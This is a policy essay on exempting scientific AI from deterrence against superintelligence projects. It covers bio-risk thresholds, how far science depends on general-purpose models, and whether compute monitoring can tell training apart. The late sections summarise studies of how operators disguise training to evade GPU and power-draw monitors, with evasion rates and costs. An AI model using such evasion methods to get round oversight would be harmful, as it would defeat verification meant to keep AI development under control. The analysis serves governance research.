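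Anthropic used two thresholds for biological risk in 2026. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with some technical background to make known kinds of weapon, and the higher one if it could give capable teams the expert help they would need to make novel weapons of catastrophic scale. According to NTI, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview between these thresholds in April 2026, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an equivalent rating. Anthropic described the remaining risk of a biological catastrophe as "very low but not negligible".

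A protein-design tool does little to meet the lower threshold, because it gives a beginner no instructions. It might matter more for the higher threshold, because it can propose molecules that an expert would not have thought of. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience describes biological tools as narrow but highly capable, and therefore expects them to need different safeguards from frontier models. Biological tools and frontier models are more worrying together than separately. The Frontier Model Forum cites early tests in which language-model agents chose and operated several biological tools, which could spare users much of the expertise that these tools now require. An exemption for a design tool should not automatically extend to an agent that operates it.

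### When a state's model would justify a threat

The risk of misuse by terrorists depends on who has access to the models. Suppose an extremist downloads a protein model that a Chinese university has published. If the United States sabotaged the university's computers, the extremist would still have the model, and the sabotage would harm people who had no part in the plot. The American government could fairly ask the university to be more careful about what it publishes, and could itself improve DNA screening and watch for outbreaks. Threatening the university would mainly give Chinese scientists a reason to hide their work.

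Hendrycks seems to agree. He signed an expert statement on AI and biology hosted by NTI, so he presumably takes the danger of misuse seriously, but in his interview he doubted that biological capability would lead one superpower to sabotage another. His doubt seems justified for most pathogens, because an epidemic would probably spread back to the country that started it, and a victim with nuclear missiles could still fire them.

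A biological weapon would come closer to giving a state decisive power if the state could protect its own population in advance and conceal its responsibility long enough that the victim did not know whom to punish. AI might make both easier. Design tools also speed up work on vaccines, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that expert groups, including states, may want AI agents that leave less evidence of who was responsible. But vaccinating hundreds of millions of people without explaining why would be very hard to keep secret. The victim could also still retaliate from its submarines at sea, and a government that had just lost a large part of its population might not wait for conclusive proof before doing so.

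States also have reason to fear accidents. A laboratory studying vaccines could create a dangerous virus and accidentally start a pandemic, which might kill people in every country. This resembles the loss of control that MAIM is also meant to prevent, except that a virus would escape instead of a model. Better containment at the laboratory would reduce the risk, but switching off the computers would not contain organisms that scientists had already made.

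Sabotage would also achieve much less against a biological model than against a bid for superintelligence, which needs enormous data centres for as long as it continues. A genome model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a copy fits on a cheap portable drive, and destroying the data centre after training would achieve little, as with a weather model. Many biological tools need only modest computing, according to Zakaria, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds that a fairly large number of research groups in many countries develop them. Stopping a weapons programme would require attacking its laboratories and factories, and bombing a building full of pathogens could release them.

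A state's biological model would justify a deterrent threat only if it were part of a weapons programme, and the threat should be aimed at the programme. Strong evidence of such a programme would include secret production plants, work on delivering an agent to a target, or orders to prepare for its use. A model's ability to design proteins would be weak evidence on its own, because a country with a pharmaceutical industry can be expected to have such a model.

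Military funding would also be weak evidence that a model is meant for weapons. The National Academies recommended that the US Department of Defense pay for AI design tools to speed up vaccines and treatments against biological attack. If the department did so, Chinese analysts would see the American military training models on dangerous pathogens, and the American explanation that the work was defensive would be true. American analysts would have the same difficulty judging Chinese military projects. Denying the exemption to every military project would leave some defensive research exposed to threats, but granting it to any project described as defensive would let weapons projects qualify too.

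A workable exemption could cover structure predictors and most protein-design models with little inquiry, since public evidence gives no reason to think that either could give a state decisive power. If a genome model was trained on viruses that infect humans or livestock, a rival could reasonably ask what the project is for and which laboratories test its designs. The owner could refuse to answer and forgo the exemption. American policy on risky research already takes into account the physical work and the people involved, as well as the model. According to the Congressional Research Service, rules that the White House issued in July 2026 prohibit purely computational research only if it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country the government distrusts.

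### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate to check whether its members comply. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

States have a stronger motive to threaten one another because the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A government that remembers this will put little trust in a rival's signature. It can't send inspectors to a suspicious laboratory, so it may want another way to deter cheating. AI will add to the worry if it lets a smaller,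 less visible programme do more.

But the same gap makes it more likely that a threat will be carried out against the wrong target. Suppose that two out of 100 suspicious biology projects are part of weapons programmes, and that an intelligence service identifies 90% of the real ones but also accuses 10% of the innocent ones. On average, it will accuse 1.8 guilty projects and 9.8 innocent ones, so about five in six accusations will be false. These figures are invented, but biology is likely to produce this pattern because so much legitimate research looks suspicious to outsiders.

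Governments have made mistakes of this sort. In 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because it believed the factory was linked to nerve gas. Many experts and some American officials later doubted the evidence. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States publicly claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, but investigators never found any.

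On balance, the lack of verification weakens the case for threatening biological models. It makes suspicion more reasonable, but it leaves an innocent government with no accepted way to show that it should be spared. Rivals could reduce the risk of mistaken attacks by sharing evidence about particular projects before acting on it. Official cooperation between the United States and China on biosecurity is difficult, but NTI reports that unofficial meetings between their experts still work. Scientists at those meetings could at least explain what a genome model is for.

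## How far scientific systems depend on general-purpose models

A genome model can be trained on DNA alone, but some biologists now build their models from language models or have a language model run the study. The fourth premise of the argument for exemption is that narrow systems neither need frontier general-purpose models nor help to advance them. If narrow systems do need those models, a state that stops its rival's most advanced AI also damages its rival's science, whatever it has promised. An exemption for science protects part of the project that the threat is meant to stop if narrow systems help to advance general-purpose models.

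One way to test the premise is to imagine removing the general-purpose model and ask what would still work. The answer depends on which of four main relationships the scientific work has to that model.

  * Developers train a scientific model from scratch on scientific data.
  * Developers take a general-purpose model and train it further on scientific data.
  * A general-purpose model directs scientific tools, such as databases and specialised models.
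  * A specialised system speeds up the development of frontier AI.

A milder version of the test keeps all existing models and removes only stronger future ones. This version is more realistic if deterrence works, because a state that gives in to a threat cancels its next training run but can keep using its current models.

### Models trained from scratch

AlphaFold, ECMWF's weather model AIFS, the crystal generator MatterGen and the genome model Evo 2 all pass the stricter test easily, because none of them uses a language model between its input and its output. If every language model disappeared tomorrow, AlphaFold would still turn amino-acid sequences into structures, and AIFS would still produce a ten-day forecast in a few minutes.

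Developers of narrow scientific systems don't need language models to improve them. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to a narrow, specialised body of data that scientists collected over decades. Improving on AlphaFold would probably require more laboratory measurements, which a larger chatbot doesn't supply.

Scientific systems depend indirectly on general-purpose models to some extent. Engineers now write much of their code with language models and would work more slowly without them. But programmers did not yet have such help when Google DeepMind built the version of AlphaFold that won its creators a Nobel Prize. Scientific models could also keep using the designs they have already borrowed from language models, such as the transformer.

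### Models adapted from language models

In October 2025 Google and Yale University released C2S-Scale, a 27-billion-parameter cell-biology model built on Gemma, Google's family of open language models. It uses a method called Cell2Sentence, which turns measurements of a cell's gene activity into text by listing the genes' names from most to least active. A language model that reads enough of these "cell sentences" learns which genes tend to be active together. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) describes how a simple formula linking a gene's rank to its activity turns the sentences back into measurements with little loss. A much smaller model in the same family learned from over 57 million human and mouse cells, using the 200 most active genes in each.

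*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes the project that made C2S-Scale known. Many tumours escape the immune system because they display too few of the molecular signals that would reveal them. The researchers searched in three steps for a drug that would increase this display, but only where a little interferon, an immune-signalling protein, was already present.

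  1. They gave the model data from patients' samples in which tumour and immune cells were interacting and interferon was low.

  2. They gave it data from isolated cells with no immune surroundings.

  3. They simulated the effect of more than 4,000 drugs in both settings and looked for those that the model expected to work only in the first.

Between 10 and 30% of the drugs the model highlighted already had some support in the literature, which is modest evidence that the list was not arbitrary. Silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2, was among those without such support. The researchers tested it on human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the model's training data. The drug alone had no effect on the display of immune signals, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect. Together they increased it by about 50%. This confirms the prediction in cells in a dish,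 though not in patients, and the account comes from Google itself.

It is less clear whether the model needed Gemma. Azizi and Perozzi report that their smaller models could not pick out an effect that depended on the surroundings, so size seems to have mattered. But they did not compare C2S-Scale with a model of the same size trained only on cell data, so their results don't show how much it benefited from what Gemma had learned from ordinary text.

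C2S-Scale needs Gemma only as a starting point. The finished model contains its own adapted copy of the weights, and van Dijk Lab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card* explains how anyone can download it and run it locally. Repeating the adaptation would not take much computing. If the 27-billion-parameter model made one pass through the smaller model's 57 million cells, with four tokens for each gene name, it would process about 46 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that would take roughly 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Even the MIRI draft treaty would allow further training of an older model with more than ten times that much computing.

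OpenAI made a similar model for proteins, GPT-4b micro, with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), its developers started from a scaled-down version of the language model GPT-4o to keep some of its knowledge. They then trained it mostly on protein sequences, along with biological text and data on protein structures. They paired many of the proteins with written descriptions, related sequences from other species, or proteins known to interact with them, so users could describe the protein they wanted in a prompt.

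Retro's scientists used the model to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. The natural versions typically convert fewer than 0.1% of cells. Over 30% of the model's variants of one factor, SOX2, switched on stem cell markers better than the natural protein, although they differed from it by an average of more than 100 of its 317 amino acids. For the other factor, KLF4, the hit rate was nearly 50%. Conventional screens, which change a few amino acids at a time, usually succeed less than 10% of the time.

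Together, the best variants raised the markers more than fiftyfold. Retro repeated the experiment with cells from several donors, another cell type and another way of delivering the proteins, and checked that the resulting stem cells had normal chromosomes. That is more laboratory confirmation than C2S-Scale has had. But both companies gain from a good result, and OpenAI discloses that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested in Retro.

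The experiment compared GPT-4b micro with conventional screening, not with a protein model trained from scratch. ESM3, which did not start as a language model, has also produced a working protein very different from any known one. So the main advantage of starting from GPT-4o may be that users can make requests in words. OpenAI has not made GPT-4b micro broadly available, so its users depend on the company more than users of C2S-Scale depend on Google. If OpenAI's computers stopped working, Retro might lose the model, but it would keep the proteins it had already made.

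### Language models that direct the work

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, could not form hypotheses without the company's Gemini language model. Some copies of Gemini propose hypotheses, others criticise, rank and revise them, and a human scientist decides which are worth testing. In one early trial, the system proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had already confirmed the explanation without publishing it, though the group's earlier papers contained some of the clues.

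The newer products combine language models with scientific tools and data, and the tools can remain usable without the language model. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an application that combines the company's Claude models with software researchers already use. GPT-Rosalind and Microsoft's Quine also draw on scientific datasets such as DNA sequences, according to Scripps News. Biomni, from Stanford University, collects hundreds of biomedical tools, software packages and datasets into one system for an AI agent, according to Anthropic's account of scientists who use Claude.

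*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes a protein-design campaign that shows how much each part contributes. Anthropic asked two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, for small proteins that would bind tightly to 15 targets, which is how many drugs work. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should bind, generated candidates, refined them on a computer and selected 30 per target. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder.

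Claude designed the proteins using publicly available specialist models, the same ones that human protein designers use. In each of the larger sessions, it had up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time to run them. Adaptyv Bio, which has a commercial interest in the arrangement, describes three layers: a general model plans the campaign, specialist models design the proteins, and an automated laboratory measures them. The specialist models still work without Claude, but a human expert has to run them, which takes days and often weeks. Anthropic puts the typical success rate at 10 to 15% and Claude's at 23 to 35%, but the typical figure comes from a public database that covers other targets, budgets and levels of skill.

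The same campaign is useful evidence on whether stronger models matter. When each model worked on all its targets in one session, Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% and Opus 4.8 had 22.6%. Those percentages fit 104 and 88 binders out of 390 designs each, a difference that could easily be chance. Opus 4.8 was also the only model to succeed against TNFα, an inflammatory protein on which several expert groups have failed. Mythos Preview's hit rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, but it also had more than twice as much chip time per target. The extra computing for the specialist models may have helped as much as a better language model would have.

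### The enzyme finding of September 2026

Anthropic has made a bolder claim for Claude in genetics. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the first result from a biology laboratory the company set up that spring. The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) and other press reports describe the following steps.

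  1. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised, and gave it five examples of the enzyme.

  2. About 950 Claude agents wrote their own search software and examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours.

  3. The agents selected about 3,500 candidates, then 20, and wrote a report on each of the 20.

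  4. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside one enzyme's gene, in a virus that infects bacteria. It measured the repeats and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

  5. Human scientists took over and found in the laboratory that the repeats give rise to a series of distinct short RNAs.

The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. But nobody knows what the new system does, and the work has not yet been peer-reviewed. Goel explains that scientists had already found the enzyme in such a virus, so Claude's contribution was to notice the arrangement around it.

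Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain why this kind of discovery might need a general model. Ordinary software sorts genes by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities that those features don't capture. Human experts notice oddities but can't read billions of sequences. The agents used about 210 million tokens, only about a thousand for each enzyme, so conventional software presumably did most of the first sorting. The language model's advantage was that it could look closely at what remained without being told what to look for.

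Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He told the New York Times that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 (carried by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent application that includes the enzymes. His group had not published its findings, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude while using it for code and other tasks. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, confirmed that many people in the field knew about the work.

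Mestre at first suspected that Anthropic had trained a later model on his drafts. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre accepts that he cannot prove that anyone took his work. He told CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, that he now thinks a more likely explanation is that scientists guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six people behind the paper are senior molecular biologists.

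Mestre's account is useful for the removal test even if all of Anthropic's denials are correct. He found the enzymes a year before Anthropic released Claude, so people could find them without it. It is less clear whether they could have found the repeats without it, because although his group identified their RNA more than a year before the announcement, he was by then using Claude for much of his work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Human biologists were therefore close to this finding or already had it. Claude's clear contribution was speed, since Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months for the search.

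### Specialised systems that speed up AI

A system can pass the removal test and still fail the other half of the premise. Google's AlphaChip contains no language model, so it would keep working if every language model disappeared. It places the large blocks of a new processor one at a time, receives a score based on factors such as wiring length, and improves with practice. But Google has used it to help design several generations of its TPUs, the chips on which the company trains its own AI models, so AlphaChip's designs would help train replacements for the lost language models.

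Researchers disagree about how much AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out chips, improves chip design. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that in hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months. A group at the University of California, San Diego, later found that older methods and commercial software generally did better, and the chip designer Igor Markov argued that the original comparisons were unsound. Google's team replied that the critics had not first trained the system on other chips, as its method requires, and had used much less computing power. If the critics are right, a rival would lose little by exempting AlphaChip from its threats, but it would have little reason to believe this while Google advertises the system's benefits.

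AlphaEvolve, also from Google, does depend on language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a population of computer programs that improves by something like natural selection, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the steps. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs for the task. The system picks some of the better programs so far, has a language model alter them, runs and scores the new versions, keeps the best correct ones and repeats. Without the language model, the system could make only random changes, which rarely improve a program. But the programs it had already found would still work.

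AlphaEvolve can do science or help to build AI, depending only on its evaluator. Mathematicians have used it to construct new geometric objects. With a different evaluator, it can look for faster ways to train a language model. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the code for multiplying matrices among AlphaEvolve's uses, and matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Google says that AlphaEvolve has shortened the training of its Gemini models. Saving even 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run would free 10^24 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft would allow for any run.

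An exemption for "algorithm discovery" would be a mistake, even if it covered only mathematicians when it was signed. A rival would have to monitor what users asked the system to improve, and users could change that in an afternoon. AlphaChip is easier to deal with, because states could leave chip design off any list of exempt sciences.

Most scientific models don't raise this difficulty. A frontier laboratory that lost AlphaFold or AIFS would train its next language model just as fast. A materials model might one day find a better material for chips, but any benefit to AI would be years away.

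### Where specialised models still do better

Comparisons on the same task are scarce, and the clearest come from single-cell biology. In one common test, models identify a cell's type from its gene activity, and the usual standard is scGPT, a model trained from scratch on cells. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reviews an earlier attempt to fine-tune language models of up to 13 billion parameters on cell sentences, which fell short of scGPT. C2S-Scale and its predecessor did much better, but only after long and expensive training on large, specially prepared collections of cells, and it was mostly this specialised data that closed the gap.

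Language models can also take much more computing time to run. The 2026 benchmark of methods for generating synthetic cell data included a small Cell2Sentence model with 410 million parameters. The testers estimated that running the model at full scale would occupy a single chip for several weeks, and they dropped that part of the test.

General-purpose models do better than specialised ones at work with many different steps. In the chemistry half of Anthropic's August report, Claude Opus 5 received the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. It worked out an undocumented file format without the manufacturers' software. Within 25 minutes it had processed both files and put the purity at 96.4%; the laboratory's own figure was 96.33%. This was one routine sample, and the laboratory's specialised software and a trained chemist could do the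 same job, but no single specialised model could have.

The best argument that science depends mainly on specialised systems is that they still make the predictions laboratories test. Claude's protein campaign used them from beginning to end. They are cheap, and biologists can improve them by collecting data. The general model mostly saves experts time at the computer, and a shortage of that time is often not what holds science back. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Anthropic itself says that many aspects of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operational bottlenecks than on scientific capability.

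However, experts' time is scarce, and a tool that few people can operate does less good than one that any laboratory can use. General models may also be indispensable in fields where nobody has built a specialised model, most obviously mathematics. Anthropic reports that AI agents are solving several of Paul Erdős's open problems a month, some of which had stood for decades. Working scientists also act as though these models matter. Mestre says that Claude completely changed how he did science. After the enzyme dispute he began closing down his projects with Claude, but he is moving to other companies' models rather than going back to working without one.

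The argument for specialised systems seems stronger in biology and weather forecasting, where the hard part is getting the measurements, than in mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments.

### What a freeze would leave

Existing models are enough for most of this general-purpose work. C2S-Scale, released in 2025, was built on an older open language model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and it also reports good results with models that anyone can download. Opus 4.8 did nearly as well at protein design as a stronger Anthropic model. Many scientists already work without the strongest models, because Anthropic blocks protein design for general users of Claude Fable 5 to prevent misuse. If deterrence froze general-purpose AI at its present level, scientists could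 spend years applying the models they already have.

A freeze would still hold back science, and the loss would grow over time. Azizi and Perozzi found an ability in their largest model that the smaller ones lacked, and nobody knows what a model ten times better would find in the same data. The enzyme search used Mythos 5, one of the most capable models of 2026, and an older one might have missed the repeats. But an exemption can't prevent this loss, because a stronger general-purpose model built for biologists would be as useful for AI research as any other. Promising to spare it would protect the kind of project that worries rivals most.

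Scientists would be worse off if a state carried out its threat than if it only made it. If saboteurs cut the power to a data centre that was both training a forbidden model and serving an existing one to the public, every laboratory that rented the existing model would lose access the same day. A laboratory that had downloaded C2S-Scale or AlphaFold would be unaffected. A government that wanted its science to survive a confrontation would do well to keep working copies of open models on its own machines, whatever its rivals had promised.

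The fourth premise is more defensible if it requires only that an exempt system not need a general-purpose model stronger than those already public, and not help anyone build one. AlphaFold, AIFS and C2S-Scale all meet this condition, though the stricter rule against anything derived from a language model would exclude C2S-Scale. Protecting C2S-Scale gives its owner little that a rival should fear, because restoring all of its general abilities would only produce roughly the Gemma model that everyone can already download. GPT-4b micro would not qualify so easily, because its starting point is secret, and a research agent that ran on a frontier model would not qualify.

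## Shared chips and data centres: what a rival can tell apart

A laboratory can run C2S-Scale on its own machine, but training a successor takes the same kind of chips that AI companies use to train chatbots. This is a problem for the fifth premise of the argument for exemption, that a rival can tell exempt systems apart from the projects that deterrent threats are aimed at. An inspector with a genome model's training records could probably tell the difference. A foreign intelligence service may know only a building's location, its power use and roughly which chips its owner bought, and the building may contain both kinds of work.

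### Who shares the machines

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order directing the US Department of Energy to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. Scientists are to use the platform to train scientific foundation models and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order therefore puts some of the narrowest AI systems and some of the most general ones on the same machines. The department also maintains America's nuclear weapons, which would give a Chinese analyst more reason to worry. A month earlier, the department had announced two new machines for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Equinox will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice will have 100,000. AI companies buy the same chips for their largest models.

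Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. Medical researchers use it to develop tools for reading scans, and a group led by University College London has used it to train language models to work in Welsh. Commercial clouds serve customers with even less in common. The Arc Institute trained its genome model Evo 2 on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, where Anthropic also trains models.

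Scientific and other AI work shared chips before the present boom. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a university cluster with 448 Nvidia chips, on which the researchers ran image-recognition networks, the language model BERT, and graph networks of a type chemists use to model molecules. The US Air Force helped pay for the research.

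### How quickly a scientific machine could do something else

The estimate by Scher and colleagues that sixteen H100 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week is, more exactly, 7.3 days. It assumes that the chips work at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. That is about 117 days of work for a single chip, so for any other cluster:

days needed = 117 × (training compute ÷ 10^22) ÷ number of chips

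Ten thousand such chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 1.2 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 117 days. The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. The table applies the same per-chip rate to clusters of other sizes.

| Number of chips | Cluster of that size | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest unmonitored cluster in the MIRI draft | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
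| 2,000 | Roughly Evo 2's training cluster | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| 5,448 | Isambard-AI | 31 minutes | 2 days | 7 months |
| 10,000 | Equinox | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | Solstice | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

These figures are rough. Blackwell chips are faster than H100s, but large projects lose time to faults and to chips waiting for one another. Even after any plausible correction, the declared purpose of a building like Equinox would be a poor guide to what its chips could do within a few months.

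Sharing a machine makes the largest projects somewhat harder to hide. An operator who took over all of Equinox for 117 days would have to turn away its scientists, and some of them would complain in public. But a run of 10^24 FLOP would take only about as long as an ordinary maintenance shutdown, so it could be passed off as one.

### What could mark out a narrow training run

A computing job's size and length are the easiest signs to observe. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that frontier training would stand out by how many chips it uses, how steadily they run near full speed, and how they communicate as they divide up the work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that cloud companies already have some of this information, because their billing data show who has rented many chips joined by a very fast network, which makes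 large-scale training more likely. The companies could also ask customers to declare what they are running and check the declarations against these records.

A foreign government without such records must first find the chips. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

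Communication between chips can distinguish training from running a finished model. During training, the chips must repeatedly combine their results, which takes a fast network. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors could require slow cables, which would let a site run existing models but not train large new ones. A weather service could accept this for its daily forecasts, but would need a faster network somewhere to train the next version of a large model.

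None of these signs shows what a model is about. A small weather project looks different from a frontier language model because it is small, but size doesn't distinguish a genome project that uses 2,000 chips. Someone has to look at the data and code to find out what the model is for. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work to check that it gives the declared result. All of this requires the owner's cooperation or a spy with very good access.

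### Identifying work from its physical traces

Several research groups have tried to work out what a chip is doing without seeing its data or code. Tang and colleagues used a program to identify which of 26 neural networks was running, based on a minute of readings from each chip, such as its power draw, temperature and memory use. Their best simple method was right up to 93% of the time. This is the most encouraging result for an exemption, because the 26 included networks for molecules as well as for language. But graph networks accounted for fewer than 4% of the jobs, so the program could have scored well overall while doing badly on them. The networks were also standard published designs, and nobody was trying to hide one.

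More recent studies have focused on whether a chip is training a model at all. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from the sensors built into nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Over 1,404 runs, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training runs. These included 65 runs of conventional scientific computing, such as simulating the motion of many bodies that attract one another, so the method should rarely mistake an ordinary simulation for AI training. An inspector who relied on it would also need some assurance that the owner had not altered the readings.

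Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to their program. They used only one chip, and all seventeen AI models were language models. Someone also has to fit the probe, so the method suits inspectors rather than spies outside the data centre.

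A meter on a building's power supply would be less intrusive, but experts disagree about how much it could reveal. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) are more hopeful in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When many chips train one model, they compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. They looked for this rhythm in five-minute recordings and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

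They tested the method on simulated power data, not on a real data centre, and accept that other work with a regular cycle can set it off. Their result doesn't contradict the warning about climate simulations, because the meter can detect a regular cycle but not what causes it.

Even a perfect training detector would not be enough for an exemption. It would correctly flag the training of a large protein model, but the rival still would not know whether the model was learning from protein data or from general internet data. Many protein models use the same transformer design as language models, so their power use may look much the same. Of these experiments, only the small, cooperative test by Tang and colleagues tried to tell scientific training from other kinds.

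### When the operator has something to hide

A determined operator could disguise its work, but this would usually slow the work or require more computing. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's program fell to between 43 and 87% against the hardest disguises they tried. Gargiulo and Kulp's program caught their hardest case 48 to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once they had added a rule aimed at it. Their disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. In the data-centre simulations, 13% of runs with the most effective disguise went undetected for a whole day. A small-scale test suggested that this disguise would require 93% more computing to produce an equally good model, which would lengthen the 117-day run on 10,000 chips to about 225 days.

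A government might accept that delay if it believed the result would give it decisive power. It might also hide a project inside a larger body of permitted work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham conclude that power readings alone set only a weak limit on how much hidden computing an operator could do.

In the experiment closest to an exemption, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip doing its declared work and then flagged anything that looked different. Unlike the usual method, this doesn't require examples of forbidden work or a list of possible disguises. On one H200 chip that was supposed to be either running a model or idle, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000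 chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need some way to combine the readings.

The greater difficulty is that exempt science includes training. Kimpson found that when the recordings of permitted work contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training. In his experiment, the training was in the recordings because of a fault, but with a genome project it would be unavoidable, because the permitted work is itself training. A better monitor could perhaps learn to recognise one particular training run and flag any other, but nobody has shown this yet.

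### Arnold's objection and the reply to it

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks poor visibility threatens MAIM as a whole, not only its exceptions. He sets out four difficulties in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

  1. Chips, computing power and data centres are imperfect signs of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms.

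  2. Progress may come too suddenly for a rival to notice and respond.

  3. Many laboratories are working on advanced AI, some at several sites, so there is a great deal to watch.

  4. Watching is itself provocative. A spy who can judge how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal the methods, and the rival has reason to answer with secrecy and false information.

A rival could err in either direction. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and American officials mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and prepare to sabotage it. In the opposite case, they miss an important new design and respond too late. Arnold acknowledges the passage on acceptable use in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but he doubts that either country would make the distinction accurately and in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly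 describes the proposed red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they deny that MAIM is to blame. They argue that without a deterrence policy, states racing to build superintelligence would be just as ignorant of one another's progress and just as tempted to strike early. They also think that threats can improve visibility, because the prospect of sabotage gives governments a strong reason to allow foreign inspections of their data centres, which they would otherwise be reluctant to do.

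This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that abandoning MAIM would make the problem go away. It helps less with an exemption, because the observer has more to work out. A government that only wants to stop superintelligence can wait until several signs agree, such as enormous power use, a recruitment drive and stolen documents that mention automated research. A government that has promised to spare science must also determine what each suspicious machine is doing, including the harmless ones. The pressure for transparency would probably help most where the owner has little to lose by being open, as with ECMWF, which already publishes its weather models. A company with a valuable protein model might let its own government's inspectors in, but it has good reason to fear that foreign inspectors would take its methods home.

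### Exempting a building, a run or a finished model

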